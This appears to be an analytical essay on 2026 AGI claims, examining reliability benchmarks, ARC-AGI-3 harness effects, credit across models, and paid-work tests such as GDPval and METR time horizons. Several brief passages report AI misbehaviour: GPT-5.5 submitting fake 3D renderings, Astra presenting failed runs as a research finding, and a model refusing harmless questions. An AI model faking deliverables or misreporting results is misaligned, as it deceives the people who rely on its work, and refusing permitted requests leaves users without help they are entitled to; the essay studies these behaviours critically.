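| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| People | 90.8% | Not tested |

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September claims, failed the strict test on about one family in six. Small differences between models on single tries also became large on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues count such refusals as failures.

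These results don't show that models are less dependable than people. On single tries the best models did better than the human volunteers, who worked without calculators and answered only the first question in each family. Nobody asked the volunteers to answer 16 times in a row. Their errors might have been careless slips, which would lower a strict score sharply, or misunderstandings confined to a few questions, which would lower it less. The selection of questions also favored people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which models had failed, which makes models look worse than they would on everyday questions, and then removed those that too many people got wrong, which makes people look better.

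The strict score also mixes inconsistency with inability. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so it failed nearly the same 2% of questions every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they almost always solve something in each family at least once. But one correct answer in 16 is a generous standard for having an ability. A model that can count the mugs in one picture but miscounts them in a similar one every time still seems to lack some ability.

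The missing abilities are mostly visual. Errors in perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either gave the solution to a well-known puzzle, overlooking the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise.

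The benchmark also provides some of the clearest evidence of jaggedness. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Over 19 kinds of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so tasks that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that were difficult for models, so the correlation might be different for a random sample of tasks.

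The reversal matters for any score borrowed from human testing. Intelligence tests for adults often skip the easiest items, assuming that someone who can solve the hard ones can solve those too. That is a sensible way to save time with people, but with these models it would leave out exactly the questions they get wrong. This strongly supports DeepMind's requirement to include tasks that people find easy.

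How reliable an AGI must be depends on the length of the work and on whether the system notices its own mistakes. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. People also make mistakes in long tasks, but they often catch and correct them. *Humanity's First Exam* uses single questions, so it can't measure this kind of recovery. DeepMind lists this ability mainly under metacognition, one of the faculties that still lacked good tests in March.

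## Learning unfamiliar tasks, and which system gets the credit

DeepMind's protocol treats learning as one of ten mental abilities. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC tests, gave it a much larger role in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) builds on this idea by defining AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

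### Learning and stored skill

Chollet's complaint about ordinary tests is that developers can buy a high score. With enough training data or enough hand-written rules, they can bring a machine to almost any level at a fixed task, as DeepMind did with Go, and nobody learns much about how the machine would handle a different one. His measure therefore compares the skill with what went into producing it. In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

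(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system had when it started the task, and experience is what it has seen of the task since. Generalising is harder the more the test differs from both. Suppose two learner drivers start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after 10 hours of lessons and the other after 40. They would do equally well on a driving test, but Chollet's measure would give the faster learner a higher score. A car with a stored program for every street in one town might also pass the test, but it would score close to zero on Chollet's measure because it wouldn't need to generalise.

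Chen and colleagues are right that a slow learner can become as skilled as a fast one. But predicting how a system would handle a job it wasn't trained for requires knowing how it learns, and its current skills are only indirect evidence of that.

The formula is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has a good way to measure the prior knowledge in a large part of the internet. The ARC tests avoid this problem by using tasks that need very little knowledge. For example, a player has to understand that objects persist and what it means for one thing to be inside another, but doesn't need to know any facts or words.

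### From coloured grids to games

The original test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), consists of puzzles made from small grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next few years but still did badly. Scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test. In 2024 competitors who retrained a model on the examples in each puzzle reached 53.5%, and late that year OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made a similar breakthrough outside the competition.

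ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with more complicated rules, so a typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% among 1,455 teams in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and the winner reached 91.25%.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that part of commercial models' progress on both tests comes from skill stored during training. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle is no longer very new to the model. The foundation's evidence is a fragment of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 used "3" for green and "6" for magenta. ARC files use the same numbers for those colours, but the prompt had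 mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not how much that contributed to its score.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

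Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that training on the public games helps less.

To set a human standard, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody could solve each one, though a typical person could not solve them all.

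The scoring rule counts actions. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the middle person as the baseline, *h*. If an AI system completes the level in *a* actions, its score is

(*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores (20/40)², or 25%, and one that takes 60 scores 11%. Without the square, 40 actions would earn 50%, which the foundation considered too generous to systems that try things at random. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline, so a completed level earns at least 4%. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, which can make up for a slower level in the same game but can't raise the game's score above 100%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then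 gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model may reason without limit between them. The score therefore covers the experience term in Chollet's formula but leaves out prior knowledge and computing cost. The standard is also fairly demanding, because the baseline for each level excludes people who failed it. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

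### The results of 2026

At the launch in March, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Its successor Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did no better in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their games to find out why. The failures it describes are failures of learning in just the sense Chollet had in mind. The models often noticed what an action did without turning it into a plan. In one game, Opus knew within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never put the two together. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus won the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then failed the second level, where that mistake mattered.

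By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The low score still puzzled OpenAI's researchers, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries its memory between moves. When the researchers changed two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

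ARC Prize then tested Astra in September with its own harness and with one using OpenAI's recommended settings. The scores below are from the semi-private games unless marked otherwise; Faisal's December report doesn't specify which set of games it used.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Not reported |
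| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

Many news stories compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did the same, and gives the proper comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a large improvement for two months. Astra's 62.7% is also above the 48% that OpenAI gives for the average tester, though that figure is OpenAI's own estimate, published alongside results for the easier public games.

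ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's play with the human baseline level by level. In the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient for longer, because a machine might win a game but need far more exploration than a person. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

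Astra was much less economical with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished, so even the cheaper run cost about 27 times as much per game as a person's attempt. ARC Prize points out that most of the fee pays for people's time, and that electricity equal to the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. If "as efficiently as a human" covers computing cost as well as experience, Astra had not met the foundation's definition even within these games.

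### What each harness keeps

In the standard harness, a model sees the game, reasons privately, and sends a reply that ends in an action. The software carries the reply forward to the next move and discards the reasoning. The model can leave itself notes in the reply, and its instructions mention that the whole reply will carry over. In the version OpenAI examined in July, the software also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early discoveries as well as its plans.

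ARC Prize calls the alternative the Provider Adapter. It keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, the system summarises it and continues from the summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Neither feature contains information about the games.

Under the standard harness, a model doesn't remember why it made its earlier moves. It has to work out the next one from the board, a list of past moves and its own notes, much as a person with amnesia like H.M.'s would. Astra handled this far better than earlier models because it took good notes. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans.

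The scores at different reasoning settings show how much the harness matters. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, even with private reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. TNW observes that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points.

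This comparison makes the cause of the gap less clear. With private reasoning off, there should be little of it to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must explain most of the gap at that setting (96.7% against 35.2%). ARC Prize did not publish a test of each feature alone. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with reasoning off than at the "low" setting, where it scored 17.5%. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the reply, where the harness keeps it.

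The scoring rule combines completion with efficiency, so Astra's 62.7% might mean that it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, since (1/1.26)² is roughly 0.63, or that it left many levels unfinished. The second explanation is probably closer to the truth. Across the public and semi-private games and the six reasoning settings, both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting in only 167 cases, out of a possible 480 if ARC Prize ran all 80 games at every setting. The Provider Adapter solved nearly all of its semi-private cases.

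### Withheld memory or added engineering

OpenAI argues that the standard harness tests its models under conditions that never occur in use. The company trains them to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both work that way. A test that removes this reasoning gives a low score to a setup that nobody uses. Any developer can turn on the settings used for Astra.

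ARC Prize defends its harness on two grounds. The harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The first ground is solid, but the second is less convincing because the human testers didn't play under these conditions, since they remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next.

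Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind give more general reasons for testing whole systems. Companies often don't disclose how a product works inside, and its parts may be hard to separate, so isolating the model will become less practical. A score for the isolated model would also be a poor guide to what the product does. They add that the human brain also has specialised parts, and nobody tests those separately to decide whether a person is intelligent.

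They also raise the main objection to their own view. If the whole system gets the score, better software makes the same model more intelligent, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. As a minimum safeguard, their protocol requires that people get the same tools as the system.

The calculator objection applies only weakly to the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning supplies only what Astra worked out a few moves earlier, whereas a calculator supplies answers its user didn't work out. The point about equal tools does apply, though. ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad, while Astra had a much fuller record of its past reasoning than people have of theirs. With pencil and paper, the testers might have needed fewer actions, so the 96% figure could be somewhat too high.

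The objection is much stronger against a harness designed for these games. The foundation asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Evidently the engineers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, and their ideas accounted for much of the score. According to the website Noqta, Chollet therefore rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings open to every user. ARC Prize now reports results from its two harnesses separately, on the grounds that they measure different things.

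That is a change from April, when the foundation planned to publish no official harness scores. But it had already predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first used to prompt GPT-3 and which later became part of OpenAI's o1. Preserved reasoning may follow the same route. If a company moves it behind the interface that outsiders use, the "standard" score will go up without any change in what the product can do, which is a good reason not to attach too much importance to the boundary between model and harness.

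Some harnesses fall between a general setting and a custom strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues make a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. Without changing the models, they scored 95% with Sol and 99% with two Claude models on the public games. The method is general enough to be useful elsewhere, but the researchers chose it, not the models. They also reran games that had scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result, whereas the human testers got only one attempt.

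Outside engineering can also make up for a much weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that runs offline on a single graphics card. It tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and stores confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The competition uses different games from the ones Astra played, so the score doesn't show that this agent learns better than Astra did in the standard harness. But it is good evidence for ARC Prize's worry that a score can reflect the skill of the people who built the system.

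If the model did the engineering itself, that worry would mostly disappear. Astra wrote its own tools for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested the idea more systematically. Models built complete harnesses, played five games through them and revised them twice, and the researchers scored every version on twenty other games. The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. The two revisions raised the average score on the other games by only 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), so models didn't reliably improve the harnesses they had built.

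To test whether a harness draws out an ability the model already has or adds one, *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares how often an agent succeeds on one try with how often it succeeds at least once in many tries. If a harness mainly makes an agent more consistent, the agent without it should catch up given enough attempts. One harness, tuned for classifying text, gave small single-try gains on two new datasets. Over 64 tries, the agent solved fewer problems with the harness than without it on all the new datasets. A similar experiment with Astra would be informative. If repeated runs in the standard harness eventually solved nearly every game, the Provider Adapter would only be making an existing ability dependable.

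On the evidence so far, the Provider Adapter score is the better measure of whether the system OpenAI sells can learn these games, while the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. Brockman's claim was about what OpenAI had built, so the 99.9% score is more relevant to it. This reasoning doesn't help a reader who takes "GPT-6 Astra" to mean the network alone.

### When several systems share the credit

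The same problem arises when a company has more than one model. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra. Astra wrote the proof in a form that a computer can check, and verified it. On this account, the discovery of the proof is not further evidence that Astra was AGI, though it was natural to read it that way.

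When the AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September, outside mathematicians still had to examine the proof. By November, Williams counted the problem among those that OpenAI's models had resolved. In December, according to Faisal, ARC Prize cited the result more narrowly, as a proof for the "forced" Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The official statement of the prize problem accepts a proof that a smooth flow can break down under a smooth force, so such a proof can settle the prize question while leaving the case without a force open.

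Whatever its exact scope, the proof is evidence about the internal model and OpenAI's research, but only weak evidence about Astra, because checking a proof is a different task from finding one. A firm that employs a mathematician, a pilot and a translator can do all three jobs, but that doesn't mean any one employee can do all three. In the same way, a company could have a different human-level model for each mental task without having a single system that is general.

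DeepMind's argument for testing whole systems suggests a possible solution. A company could connect its models behind one interface and ask for the combination to be credited. That would be fair, but someone would have to build and test the combination. It would need to choose the right model for each task without help and pass what one model had learned to the others. It might also perform worse than the separate results suggest, since each handover between models could introduce errors.

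Assessors also use evidence from one version of a model to judge another. For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society lists no result for Astra and refers to earlier GPT models instead. This is reasonable if a new version can do everything the old one could, but that isn't always true. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

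The attribution could also help OpenAI. If Brockman meant the internal model when he said that the company had reached AGI, Astra's scores understate his case. ARC Prize had not tested the internal model, so the published results would neither confirm nor refute his claim.

### What a near-perfect score establishes

The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it kept to this after Astra's result. It gave the warning before any model had come close, so it can't fairly be accused of changing its standard after seeing the result. Its reason is that the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules, where the same action always has the same effect and there is a definite way to win. Most real tasks have none of these properties. The games are also short (people who finished one took a median of about eight minutes), so a perfect score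 doesn't show that a system can learn something over several weeks and retain it.

Failing the benchmark is more informative than passing it. If ordinary people can learn a game in eight minutes and a model can't, the model lacks something that people have, as the spring results showed. Passing removes that objection but leaves any others in place. The foundation now plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. It will have to show again that ordinary people can do these tasks, because many people rarely invent anything.

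Astra's 99.9% score still shows that it finished every game, because missing only the last level of one five-level game would take away a third of that game's score, or 0.6 points over 55 games. If the 55 are a fair sample of what the foundation's designers produce, testers can be 95% confident that Astra would fail to finish at most about one in nineteen new games. Astra finished the games on first contact, without instructions, mostly using fewer actions than the human baseline. In April the foundation had argued that reasoning models were tied to subjects they already knew, and that this was a key reason they fell short of AGI. Astra's result is strong evidence against that argument, at least for short games with fixed rules.

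The main doubt is whether Astra had practised on similar games. The foundation believes that training on imitation puzzles spoiled its two earlier tests, and a developer could generate imitation games as well. This is harder because the private games differ from the public ones, but the score alone can't separate what a model learned during the game from what it had learned before. In Chollet's terms, the test measures experience and relies on the assumption that prior knowledge was low. Results from games that weren't designed as benchmarks help a little to address this doubt. OpenAI mentions that Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after Sol's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and that data could have included a great deal about the original.

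## Outperforming people at most valuable work

Astra can win an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than people usually need, but OpenAI's definition of AGI is about paid work. Its 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is separate from the $100 billion profit figure that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles, from April 2026, focus less on AGI, but the Charter's definition is still the best-known economic one.

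It sounds practical, since employers judge work every day. But a tester would have to settle what almost every word in it means.

### What the words would require

The term "highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much autonomy a system needs. A tester could measure the share of tasks the system finishes without help, or how long it works before somebody has to step in. Either way, the tester must decide whether writing the instructions and checking the result count as help. Employees also get instructions, and managers check their work, so a reasonable standard is that the system needs no more supervision than a competent employee.

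Some later definitions drop the requirement of autonomy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It emphasises performance on tasks rather than the independent pursuit of goals. A system that needs frequent prompts could therefore meet this definition but not the Charter's.

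"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or price. Many customers will buy a machine translation that is slightly worse than a professional's if it costs a hundredth as much. Todd reads the Charter as requiring that people would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job. This reading takes price into account, and its "almost any" is stricter than the Charter's "most".

Price is a poor guide to ability because it can change when ability doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, so a system could qualify next year without being able to do anything new. An expensive system could also fail to qualify even though it can do the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. It is cleaner to ask whether the work is at least as good as people's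 and to report the cost separately.

The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, but many people who discuss AGI do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. By that standard he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with important gaps. He points out that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

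### A toy economy

Whether an AI system outperforms people at "most" work can depend on how work is measured. Suppose office work makes up 60% of the types of task people do, 40% of the hours they work and 55% of the wages they earn. Suppose also that an AI system is better than people at 90% of office work and 5% of all other work.

| Way of counting | Lead in office work | Lead in other work | Total |
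|---|---|---|---|
| Task types | 90% of 60 = 54 | 5% of 40 = 2 | 56% |
| Hours | 90% of 40 = 36 | 5% of 60 = 3 | 39% |
| Wages | 90% of 55 = 49.5 | 5% of 45 = 2.25 | 51.75% |

The system outperforms people at most work by task types and, barely, by wages. By hours it falls well short.

These figures assume that the office tasks the AI does better than people are typical in length and pay. If the 10% of task types it can't do are the best-paid ones and account for 30% of office wages, the work it does better falls from about 52% of all wages to 41%. This is realistic because models do worst at open-ended work that needs judgement, which employers often pay more for.

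If work is measured in hours, a system that outperformed people at all office work would still fall short, because office work makes up only 43% of hours. To get past half, it would also have to outperform people at about a sixth of all other work, such as nursing, cooking and building. But if the definition covers only office work, the system passes easily by all three counts. Whether to include physical work therefore matters more here than whether to count hours or wages.

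Wages are probably the most natural measure of "economically valuable" work, though they leave out unpaid work such as a parent looking after a child. But once firms can get 90% of office work from cheap software, hardly anyone will earn a wage for doing it. A tester who then counted only the work people still do for pay would find that the system was better at none of it, however much it had taken over. To avoid this, the tester has to fix the list of work as of a date before the automation, and the Charter doesn't give one.

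Nobody can yet do this sum for a real economy. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET catalogue lists 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches these tasks against 29 AI benchmarks and finds that the benchmarks cover 924 of them, or about 5%. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 health practitioner occupations. Mercor sells data and expert labour to AI companies, so it gains if people conclude that more benchmarks are needed, but even a much more generous matching would leave most work untested.

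Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at the research group MIT FutureTech, cover a wider range of work with a simpler method. They had AI attempt more than 3,000 O\*NET tasks that can be done in text, and collected over 17,000 judgements of the results from workers in those jobs. AI performance was high and improving across a wide range of tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This is some of the best evidence on how broad AI's abilities are, but restricting the tasks to text excludes much of the work that people probably still do better.

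### Evidence from paid work

Five more detailed tests come from OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety with the data company Scale AI, the evaluation nonprofit METR, Epoch AI, and the coding company Cognition. Each compares AI with a different group of people or a different standard.

| Test | Work | Comparison | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | GPT-5.4 at least as good in 83% of comparisons (March) |
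| Remote Labor Index | 240 whole freelance projects | The professional's finished work | Claude Fable 5 acceptable in 16.1% (July) |
| METR time horizons | Mostly software, machine learning and security | Contractors with about 5 years' experience | Tasks of about a working week (November) |
| Epoch's work tasks | 11 tasks from its own staff's work | Its standard for employees | Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65% of requirements (October) |
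| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | What a project's maintainer would accept | Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% (November) |

GDPval is the closest of the five to the Charter. OpenAI chose nine sectors that contribute heavily to US output, and experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human one without knowing which was which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional a little under half the time. In *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (One Useful Thing), Mollick writes that in the early results models lost mainly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly, which later models could be expected to improve on.

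GDPval's main omission is the work around each task. The model gets complete instructions and delivers one piece of work, so the test doesn't cover finding out what a client really wants or dealing with a colleague who disagrees. Mollick also stresses that it measures tasks rather than whole jobs. He teaches, does research, advises students and fills in annual reports, and an AI that took over one of these would change his job without replacing him.

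EconoTimes (2026) noted in October that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra, the model behind the September claims, which left open whether it met the company's own economic standard. The AGI Society lists other scores that OpenAI published for the model, including two that appear short of saturation: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which is also meant to cover a wide range of occupations, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

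The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects. Its 240 real commissions came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. They were worth over $144,000 in total and cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months.

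Part of this rise came from engineering and higher spending. In the July round, a second agent inspected each delivery as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. US export controls interrupted its run after 218 projects. Even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, ahead of second-placed Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%.

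The July round also showed why such tests need human graders. Automatic graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. A grader that can't use the professional software will miss this, and current agents are bad at using such software.

The 83% and 16% figures can both describe paid work on a computer because the models differ and, probably more importantly, so does the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the index has a lot of design, audio and video, in which a client can see or hear mistakes. The index's projects are also longer, and one bad file can spoil a delivery. The sample of work can therefore change the verdict as much in practice as it does in the toy economy. Similarly, GPT-5 scored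 57% on the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, but a commenter on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) points out that it managed 1.7% of the freelance projects.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think tasks should not be chosen by their share of the economy. Their benchmark concentrates on eleven fields in which they expect the best models to earn the most, such as chip design, biology and law, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in November. Their choice of fields makes sense for an investor, but the Charter's criterion is outperforming people at "most" valuable work, and a benchmark that deliberately omits whole industries can't show whether a model meets it.

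Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to automate their own organisation. They tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas of work, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the background information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

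Every piece of work behind the 65% average would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the work. The models may have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra made a mistake that would leave an employee needing close supervision for some time. It limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

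In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard for employees. The study's eleven tasks from one research organisation can show that these models can't yet replace that organisation's staff, but they are a tiny sample of the economy. Epoch also removed a task on basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Removing the task is sensible for a test of what remains difficult, but it repeats the problem of the moving list on a small scale, since a model gets no credit for work it has already taken over.

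In FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition grades each code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, a standard that programmers already apply to one another and that requires more than code that runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. That score would be easier to interpret alongside one for human programmers, since maintainers reject some of their changes too. The test also starts after someone has decided what to change, which is a large part of a senior programmer's job.

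### How long a task can be

METR's time horizon expresses ability as an amount of human work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors first attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to the AI's results, which can be written as

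P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the probability of success is 50%), and *β* sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. With *β* = 1, a system with a 40-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour one.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% for each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

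METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the doubling continued, the length would reach a working year in about 20 months.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with that projection. It reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects the early part of the trend most, because the relationship was close to linear for longer tasks.

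Measuring performance on longer tasks has had a different problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older set had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were also security puzzles and machine-learning exercises of the kind companies deliberately train on. By May 2026, METR itself was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, and its full title describes these capabilities as harder to measure.

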